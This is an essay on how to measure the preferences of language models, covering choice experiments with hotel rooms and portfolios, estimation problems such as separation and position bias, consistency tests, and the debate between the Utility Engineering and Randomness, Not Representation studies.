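Shopping agents usually choose between products that differ in several ways at once. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* combined six features of a hotel room with five prices to make 480 rooms, then paired them at random into 240 menus. It asked three models to choose room A or B from each menu at temperature zero. No menu appeared twice in a run, so the variation came entirely from differences between the rooms.

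A random utility model gives each feature a coefficient, and the coefficient on price measures how much the chooser dislikes paying. The willingness to pay for a feature is

willingness to pay = coefficient on the feature / size of the coefficient on price

The scale of the noise affects both coefficients equally, so it cancels out. The table compares some of the results, in Hong Kong dollars, with those of the hotel guests Masiero and colleagues studied in 2015.

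| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Ten further runs at temperature 0.7 gave broadly similar values, which suggests that most of the information came from the varied menus. Reversing the order of the rooms changed some features' values more. GPT-4o's value for the view rose from 116 to 365, and Llama's fell from 511 to 193.

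Varied menus can't help if the features don't affect the choice. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first room, and some small models appeared to prefer higher prices. The method also fails when one feature alone determines the choice. When the prompt described the user as a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini's choices followed price alone, so the estimator had no finite solution. GPT-4o and Llama chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of the menus. Their estimates were finite but depended on fewer than 12 exceptions per model, and implied that both models would pay to avoid a harbour view.

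Smaller price differences would help in the student's case. The prices were HK$400 apart, so a model that turns down the better room shows only that the extras are worth less than HK$400 to it. Offering the same room for HK$50 more than the cheaper one might reveal where the model's choice changes.

The opposite problem arose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying. Gemini's estimated value for club access was HK$92,562 a night, although the most expensive room cost HK$3,200. Dividing by a price coefficient close to zero produces estimates this large. The menus could show at most that club access was worth more than HK$1,600, the largest price difference between two rooms.

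Even reasonable estimates assume that a room's value is the sum of the values of its features. A club that serves breakfast might be worth less in a room with a free minibar, and this formula has no term for that interaction.

### Turning text into ratings

Language models' ratings on a five-point scale often bunch in the middle. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play consumers in 57 surveys about personal care products, which 9,300 people had already answered. When the models had to rate how likely they were to buy a product from 1 to 5, they usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people had answered 4 or 5.

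The researchers then let the models answer briefly in their own words and converted the text into ratings. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each rating r they wrote a reference statement and calculated its similarity to the answer, γ_r. The probability of each rating was then proportional to

γ_r − γ_min

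where γ_min is the lowest of the five similarities. If the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 were 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60, the answer would count as 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33% of a response at each rating. Maier and colleagues averaged the results over six sets of reference statements.

On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the match between the models' ratings and people's rose from 0.26 to 0.88 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.80 for Gemini. Agreement between the models' and people's product rankings also rose for both models, from about 80% to about 90% of the correlation between two random halves of the human sample. That correlation is the benchmark because no model can be expected to agree with people better than people agree with one another.

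The conversion itself creates spread, which overstates the improvement in the distributions. A model that wrote the same sentence 100 times would still receive a range of ratings. A second method avoided this by having the same language model read each text and assign it a single rating, guided by examples. GPT-4o's match was 0.72 with this method, so much of the improvement probably came from letting it write freely.

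A realistic distribution is also weak evidence that a model is responding to the products. When Maier and colleagues removed the personal details from Gemini's prompts, the distributions matched even better, at 0.91, but the product rankings, which matter more for measuring preferences, reached only 50% of the benchmark.

Free-text answers are useful when a model has views of different strength but rates them all 3. The researcher has to assume that distances between texts reflect strength of preference and that the reference statements suit the topic. Maier and colleagues tuned their reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys they tested the method on, so it may work less well on other surveys.

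### Stated distributions and random numbers

A model that always gives its most likely answer might still be able to give accurate probabilities for the others. Jang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o target probabilities. They first tried eight prompts for generating one random answer at a time, some of which used step-by-step reasoning. The average mismatch with the targets was at least 0.43 for every prompt. When they asked for the whole distribution at once, the average mismatch was 0.03.

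Those targets were in the prompt, so GPT-4o mainly had to repeat them. A better test used 100 opinion-poll questions for which it had to supply the percentages itself. The average mismatch with real poll results was 0.22 when GPT-4o stated the distribution directly and 0.46 when the researchers collected answers from 100 personas. For studies that need a separate answer from each persona, the researchers recommend varying the question wording and the order of the options between personas, which cut the 0.46 mismatch by 21%.

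This method is good for finding out what a model knows about a population but poor for finding out what the model itself favours. GPT-4o's "70% A, 30% B" was wrong as a description of its own behaviour, because it chose A every time. A researcher who asked Gemma 3 how often it would offer half the pot would likewise get a self-report, and would need to compare it with the model's token probabilities or its choices under different terms.

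Another option is to supply the randomness from outside, for example with a random-number tool. In Foster's stated-probability task, six models that reasoned without the tool had average errors between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. With the tool, the errors were between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce.

A random-number tool helps when a model tries to randomize but can't. If the model states its rule before it draws a number, repeated sampling is also largely unnecessary, because a rule such as "A if the number is below 0.3" gives the whole distribution. But the model doesn't have to use the tool, and Gemma 4 usually didn't in matching pennies when one prize was larger. The tool also can't supply a distribution if the model has settled on a single answer, and in the dictator game there is usually no reason to randomize.

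Asking for many choices in one conversation is not a substitute for collecting independent samples. When Foster showed the models their earlier choices and asked for a 50–50 mix, all 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter. With independent draws, only about 12 of the 48 would have. The answers vary, but treating them as independent will misestimate how much information they contain.

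### Repairing the estimator

Sometimes researchers have to work with data already collected. If the choices in those data separate completely, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate, but other estimators do.

Penalised likelihood subtracts a penalty from the fit when parameter values are extreme. The statistician David Firth proposed a widely used version in 1993. For a simple yes-or-no outcome, it amounts to adding half an observation of each kind. If we treat Gemma 3's dictator game as a choice between zero and half, its 120 answers of zero become counts of 120.5 for zero and 0.5 for half. The estimated log-odds of choosing zero are then ln(241), or about 5.5.

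That number is finite, but it depends on how many times the researcher asked. With 1,200 zeros it would be 7.8, even if all the extra answers came from rerunning the same prompts at temperature zero. The number also doesn't determine α, because the log-odds equal (0.5 − α)/λ, and an α of −0.05 with a λ of 0.1 fits as well as an α of 0.445 with a λ of 0.01. Penalties are more useful when the terms vary and the choices nearly separate, as on the student's hotel menus, because they stop a few exceptions from producing very large coefficients.

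A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher believed before seeing the data. Suppose the prior treats every α from 0 to 1 as equally likely and the noise is very small. Gemma 3's zeros rule out everything above 0.5, and the average of what remains is 0.25. If the prior had run from −1 to 1, the average would have been −0.25. In both cases the zeros set only the upper limit, and the rest of the estimate comes from the prior. Relying on the prior is reasonable if it is based on good evidence about similar models, and the researcher should publish it next to the result.

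The third possibility is to report the range. Reporting that "α is below 0.5" requires no penalty or prior, only the utility function and the assumption that errors are rare. Ranges from different questions are also easy to combine, as the two multipliers showed, and it is informative if they don't overlap. For example, giving half the pot at m = 1 implies an α of at least 0.5, and giving nothing at m = 4 implies an α of at most 0.2, so a model that did both would not fit this utility function.

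### A procedure

For someone starting a new study, the following order avoids most wasted requests:

1. Work out what players with different preferences would answer, and drop any question that they would all answer in the same way.
2. Run a small pilot with a few very different sets of terms. Present each in both orders and in two or three equivalent wordings, repeat some prompts about ten times if sampling is on, and keep the invalid replies.
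3. Sort the pilot answers by terms, position and wording. If they vary with the terms, spend the remaining requests on new terms instead of repetitions. If they vary only with position or wording, change the task before collecting more data.
4. If they don't vary at all, check that the model can state the payoffs correctly, then make the terms more extreme. In the dictator game, try a multiplier of 10, then 1,000.
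5. Once the answer changes, test terms in between to narrow the range. Repeat the questions on either side of the switch with the options reversed and the wording changed.
6. If it never changes, ask for a minimum acceptable offer or a division of a budget, or read the token probabilities if the model's weights are open.
7. Fit a utility function if the answers contain enough variation to determine its parameters, and otherwise report a range. Either way, use the result to predict the model's answers on a few new sets of terms, then ask.

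## When a repeated answer counts as a stable preference

Suppose that a shopping agent picks the same kettle in 100 runs out of 100. Someone who says that it has a stable preference for that kettle could be claiming any of three things:

- **Repeatability:** the agent gives the same answer when it gets the same prompt again.
- **Invariance:** it gives the same answer when irrelevant features change, such as the order of the list or the wording of the request.
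- **Coherence:** its answers to different choices fit one utility function, so that the price it puts on a quieter kettle is about the same on every menu.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others.

| Behaviour | Repeatable | Invariant | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first kettle on the list | Yes | No | No |
| Always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, in any order or wording | Yes | Yes | No |
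| Picks A over B in 70% of runs, in any order or wording, and less often as A's price rises | No | Yes | Yes, in a random utility model |
| Always picks the cheapest kettle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third agent never gives a fully predictable answer, yet it has a better claim to a preference than the first, which never varies.

A test of coherence is meaningful only if it restricts the utility function. A function that gives every kettle the same value fits any set of choices, because an indifferent chooser might pick any kettle. Researchers therefore also require something like "a lower price is better, other things being equal", and check whether the function predicts choices they didn't use to fit it.

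Some researchers have asked that a preference survive changes to the model as well as to the prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024) gave 19 older models three options worth 5, 10 and 20 points, in all 36 arrangements of labels and values, and measured how likely each model was to call each option "best". They then made 50 altered copies of each model by randomly switching off parts of its network. Solar and Mistral still favoured the higher values. Gemma and Llama 2 favoured them only when intact, and Roberts and colleagues called those two "brittle". This tests how the network produces the preference, so a customer who only uses the intact model has less reason to care about the result.

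### From "always" to "prefers"

The inference from a repeated answer to a stable preference has several steps:

1. The model answered X every time it received this prompt.
2. It would also answer X if the same choice came in a different order or wording.
3. It answers X because of what X offers, and would switch if X became bad enough.
4. The trade-off behind this answer also fits its other choices.
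5. Therefore it stably prefers X.

Repeating a prompt gives evidence only for step 1, repeatability. At temperature zero it gives very little evidence even for that, because later runs will almost always produce the same answer as the first.

Step 2 requires that the answer stay the same under changes that should not matter, such as the order of the options. With the options in a fixed order, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer about its politics over 99% of the time, but reversing the order changed that answer from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

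Steps 3 and 4 require coherence. A model that writes "50" out of habit in the dictator game could easily pass the first two steps. The researcher has to change the payoffs to find out whether they affect its answer.

Step 1 is enough for a company that always uses the same prompt and only wants to know what the model will do on it. But calling the answer a preference implies a prediction about other prompts, and supporting that prediction requires the other steps.

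Demanding perfection at any step would be unreasonable, because people don't achieve it either. Buchanan and Foster note that people's attitudes to risk differ between areas of life, but economists still find it useful to measure them. How far a model departs from invariance and coherence, and on which choices, matters more than whether it departs at all.

### Six consistency tests

Buchanan and Foster ran six tests on twelve models before estimating the models' risk aversion. All the tests used portfolio menus with one-token answers, and a score of 1 is perfect.

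| Test | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Put its probability on the listed labels | 0.758 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1 for every model |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.857 to 1 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually changes from worse than a reference portfolio to better | 1 for every model |
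| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds of A against B the same when a clearly worse option C joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest transitivity score, which is 0.857 in the paper's table but 0.957 in its text. A score of 0.857 means that Haiku's choices formed a cycle in about one in seven of the cases that could reveal one, whereas coin flips would produce a cycle in half of them. Some of Haiku's cycles may be sampling error on near ties, because its score comes from 25 sampled answers per menu.

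Reflexivity is much worse. The score is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

so a score of 0.1 means that one of two identical portfolios gets 95% of the probability that the labels share. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, because the investor ends up with the same portfolio whichever label the model picks. That is true of identical portfolios. They also say that position bias affects choices only when the portfolios are identical, which their own appendix contradicts: position also decided some of the choices between portfolios that traded return against risk.

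The scores depend on the wording of the prompt. Ministral's reflexivity rose from 0.09 to 0.72 when the prompt set out the portfolios more like a table, while Gemma 2's fell from 0.80 to 0.17 with a different rewording. Monotonicity stayed at 1 for all seven open-weight models in all three wordings, meaning that they continued to favour more return with less risk.

### Stable rankings and unstable intensities

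Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of the options is relatively stable but the strength of its preference is not, and that this instability affects its choices only when it is nearly indifferent between the options.

The test with the irrelevant third option helps to explain this. Its score is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the log-odds of A against B when C joins the menu. Gemma 4's score of 0.122, the lowest of the twelve, corresponds to a change of about 2.7. On the menu in the earlier example, Gemma 4 favoured the riskier portfolio by 7.6 logits. Losing 2.7 of them would still leave it choosing that portfolio 99% of the time, so its ranking would survive a large change in intensity.

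Llama 3.1 8B has the best score, 0.920, which corresponds to a change of 0.16. But its lead on the same menu was 0.12, so a change of typical size in the wrong direction would reverse its choice. A model can score well on this test because its logits hardly respond to anything. Dividing the changes by κ, the number of logits per unit of value, gives about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama, so by that measure the irrelevant option disturbs Llama more. These conversions are rough because the published scores are averages over many menus, and Buchanan and Foster don't report how often the third option reversed a ranking.

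One experiment directly tested whether position matters more near indifference. Each of the seven open-weight models received 540 pairs of mirrored menus, 180 of each of three types.

| Type of menu | Average logit gap after removing position | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio is better on both return and risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| One portfolio offers more return for more risk | 4.2 | 14% |
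| The fitted utility function values both equally | 1.8 | 42% |

This supports their reading. Position never decided a choice in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better, and its influence grew as the gap narrowed. The utility function also evidently treats some pairs in the last row as ties when the models don't. If the models valued the portfolios in that row equally, position should have decided nearly every choice, and the average gap should have been close to zero.

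A model can also be nearly indifferent between the options on many menus. When the riskier portfolio in the example returns 8%, Ministral's estimates imply a lead of 0.08 logits for the safer portfolio with the original wording, but a lead of 0.18 for the riskier one with the table-like wording. At temperature zero, and without position effects, its choice would change with the wording. Ministral's logits respond so weakly to value that it is nearly indifferent in many ordinary trade-offs. An agent whose logits respond more sharply may still often be nearly indifferent when choosing between similar kettles.

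### Patience

Cook and colleagues' estimates of patience are a harder test of coherence. In their job-search task, each set of terms (the unemployment benefit, the distribution of wages and the risk of death) gives a separate estimate of a model's discount factor. If patience were a stable preference, the estimates for one model should be roughly equal.

A repeated answer does not count as a stable preference. Within a single model and a single version of the prompt, the estimates usually had a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.3. Numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, so many of the estimates are almost as scattered as random numbers.

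The models' behaviour is much more orderly than the discount factors estimated from it. The terms and the version of the prompt explained 83% to 93% of the variation in the wage at which each model started to accept offers, but only 8% to 60% of the variation in the discount factors. The models follow some fairly regular rule, but patience in the economist's sense describes it poorly. Converting wages to discount factors also magnifies small differences.

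Some of the variation was systematic. Gemma 3's estimated discount factor was 0.26 lower when the benefit exceeded the average wage, although whether it does has nothing to do with how much a worker values the future. Gemma 3's estimate was also 0.24 higher in the job-search version than in a version about selling a financial asset, while Phi 4's was 0.38 lower in the job-search version.

Cook and colleagues say in their introduction that they found stable discounting patterns, but their data better fit their conclusion that preferences become less coherent as tasks become more complex. Complexity may not be the whole reason, though, since a model following a perfectly predictable rule of thumb could also produce estimates that vary with the terms.

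### Do models have stable preferences at all?

The most ambitious case for saying yes comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented the options in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a random utility model in which the chance of choosing x over y is

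P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an event's utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the standardized difference into a probability.

The larger models were more coherent. Fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle in the largest ones, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Because the models answered in their own words, this is probably the best evidence in the paper that the utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B".

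In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that much of this kind of evidence reflects the design of the test. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models at temperature zero, then made changes that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the answer scale or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

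The models also judged pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to reason before giving a rating had an effect of 0.77 for long-term against short-term orientation, but only 0.015 for attitudes to hierarchy. A researcher who tested only one cultural dimension could therefore have concluded that reasoning matters a lot or that it hardly matters.

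These results are good reason to distrust claims that a model "thinks like" a particular country. They don't show that models are less stable than people, because they compare the effect of changing the format with differences between countries, not with how much the same change would affect a person's answers. One of the changes treated as trivial also arguably wasn't, because Khan and colleagues had the models judge the letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and people in those roles could reasonably want different things from a letter.

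Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But when Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison between countries with a five-point scale that included "no preference", GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair. When they removed the neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. They conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

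The neutral answers weaken the claim about lives considerably, but they are also constant, and constant answers are hard to interpret. GPT-4o may value the lives equally, or it may have a stock reply to questions about whose life matters more. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated the second possibility, noting that a model may deny such preferences if someone asks outright.

Their exchange rate has a weakness of its own. They assume that the utility of saving N lives in a country is

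U(N) = a ln(N) + b

If *a* is the same for two countries, an exchange rate of ten to one means that their values of *b* differ by 2.3 times *a*. If GPT-4o's answers hardly depend on the number of lives, *a* is tiny, and even a slight lean towards one country produces an extreme exchange rate. The business traveller's enormous valuation of the hotel club also came from dividing by a number close to zero.

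A better test would vary the numbers and keep the neutral option. Suppose the choice is between saving five Americans and saving one Japanese person. A model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives should save the one, while a model that values all lives equally should save the five. If GPT-4o still answered "no preference", it would probably be giving a stock reply.

Another objection is that a model only plays a character suggested by the prompt, and a different prompt brings out a different character. The dictator game gives this some support, since Llama 4 Scout offered 1% as an adviser and 45% as Player A. But a model playing a role can still have a preference in the behavioural sense. If it plays the same character in nearly all the situations in which people use it, its users will get that character's trade-offs. The objection is stronger against measuring one role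 and generalizing to another.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Khan and colleagues accept that stable preferences may exist in specific circumstances, and say that their results don't make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid. Cook and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as stable and interpretable, but also find that it changes with the context. Much of the disagreement is about averaging. Mazeika and colleagues pool both orders of a menu, which can reveal coherent averages even if single answers change with the format. Comparing formats one at a time exposes those changes. The present evidence supports the claim that large models reliably rank options that are far apart, but it doesn't justify treating an exchange rate or a discount factor as a fixed property of the model.

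### A zero that depends on the name of the game

Gemma 3 offered nothing in all 120 baseline dictator games or when the game became a currency exchange, but it gave up about 12% when the game became a rent negotiation. These results leave open whether it has a stable preference for keeping the money.

If the new name is irrelevant, Gemma 3 fails the invariance test. One could argue that the name changes the choice, because a landlord has a relationship with a tenant but a player has none with an anonymous Player B. A utility function with an extra term for relationships could then fit both answers.

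Cook and colleagues have some evidence against that defence. In two currency versions, Gemma 3 recommended no discount on the user's leftover yen, whether the buyer was the user's best friend or an acquaintance. It would be very odd for a concern for relationships to help a tenant but not a best friend, so in the tenant case Gemma 3 was more likely drawing on what landlords usually do.

The defence is also too easy, because a researcher who adds a new term to the utility function whenever an answer doesn't fit will end up with a function that fits everything and predicts nothing. An extra term should have to predict answers to new prompts. For example, the researcher could put a long-standing tenant in the bargaining game and a stranger in the rent negotiation. The offers should vary with the person if relationships matter, and with the setting if the business setting matters.

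The offers of zero in the dictator game seem fairly firm as long as the prompt assigns no persona. Cook and colleagues steered the models by adding a "control vector" to their internal activity, which they computed by comparing prompts that asked for a rational agent with prompts that asked for a fair one. They could push Gemma 3 towards equal offers, but only at extreme strengths. This suggests that the model's preference for offering zero wasn't slight, although strengths may not be comparable across models.

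The results support the claim that Gemma 3, without a persona, stably keeps the money when it divides a pot or exchanges currency on the terms the researchers tried. Its rent answers are evidence against the much broader claim that Gemma 3 is selfish, as are the offers above zero that it made in the dictator game when it had a persona.

### A choice that follows the order of the options

A model might choose portfolio X in 95% of runs when X comes first and in 30% when X comes second. If a researcher uses both orders equally often, X's average share is 62.5% each time the experiment is repeated. Does that constant average count as a stable preference?

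The average depends partly on how often the researcher puts X first. X came first in exactly half of the prompts, but if it had come first in three quarters of them, its share would have been 79%. The method of averaging also matters. The log-odds of choosing X are 2.94 when it comes first and −0.85 when it comes second. Their mean is 1.05, which corresponds to a 74% chance of choosing X with the effect of position removed. At temperature zero, the model would always pick whichever portfolio came first, so X's share would be 50%.

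The 1.05-logit effect is the best candidate for a preference, because it doesn't depend on how often X came first. To count as one, it should also stay about the same when the question is reworded and fall when X's terms get worse. If it does, the model has a real but modest preference for X and a larger bias, 1.90 logits, towards the first option, so it is more likely to choose the other option when X comes second.

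If the model always picks the first option in both orders, even with sampling on, the researcher can't calculate the difference in value between the options or the size of the position bias from the choices. Each option gets exactly 50% of the choices when the two orders are pooled, so the random utility model of Mazeika and colleagues would treat the options as equally good. But the choices show only that any difference in value is too small to overcome the bias. The researcher could measure the bias by steadily improving one option until the model picks it from either position.

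Buchanan and Foster's figures for open-weight models can be used to estimate how large a difference in value is needed to outweigh order. Dividing each model's average position effect by κ suggests that order decides Gemma 4's choice when two portfolios differ by less than about 0.4 percentage points of return. For Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold is about 4.5 points. Both models have preferences that hold above their thresholds, but whoever writes the list determines the choice when the difference is smaller. For a shopping agent, that could be the seller.
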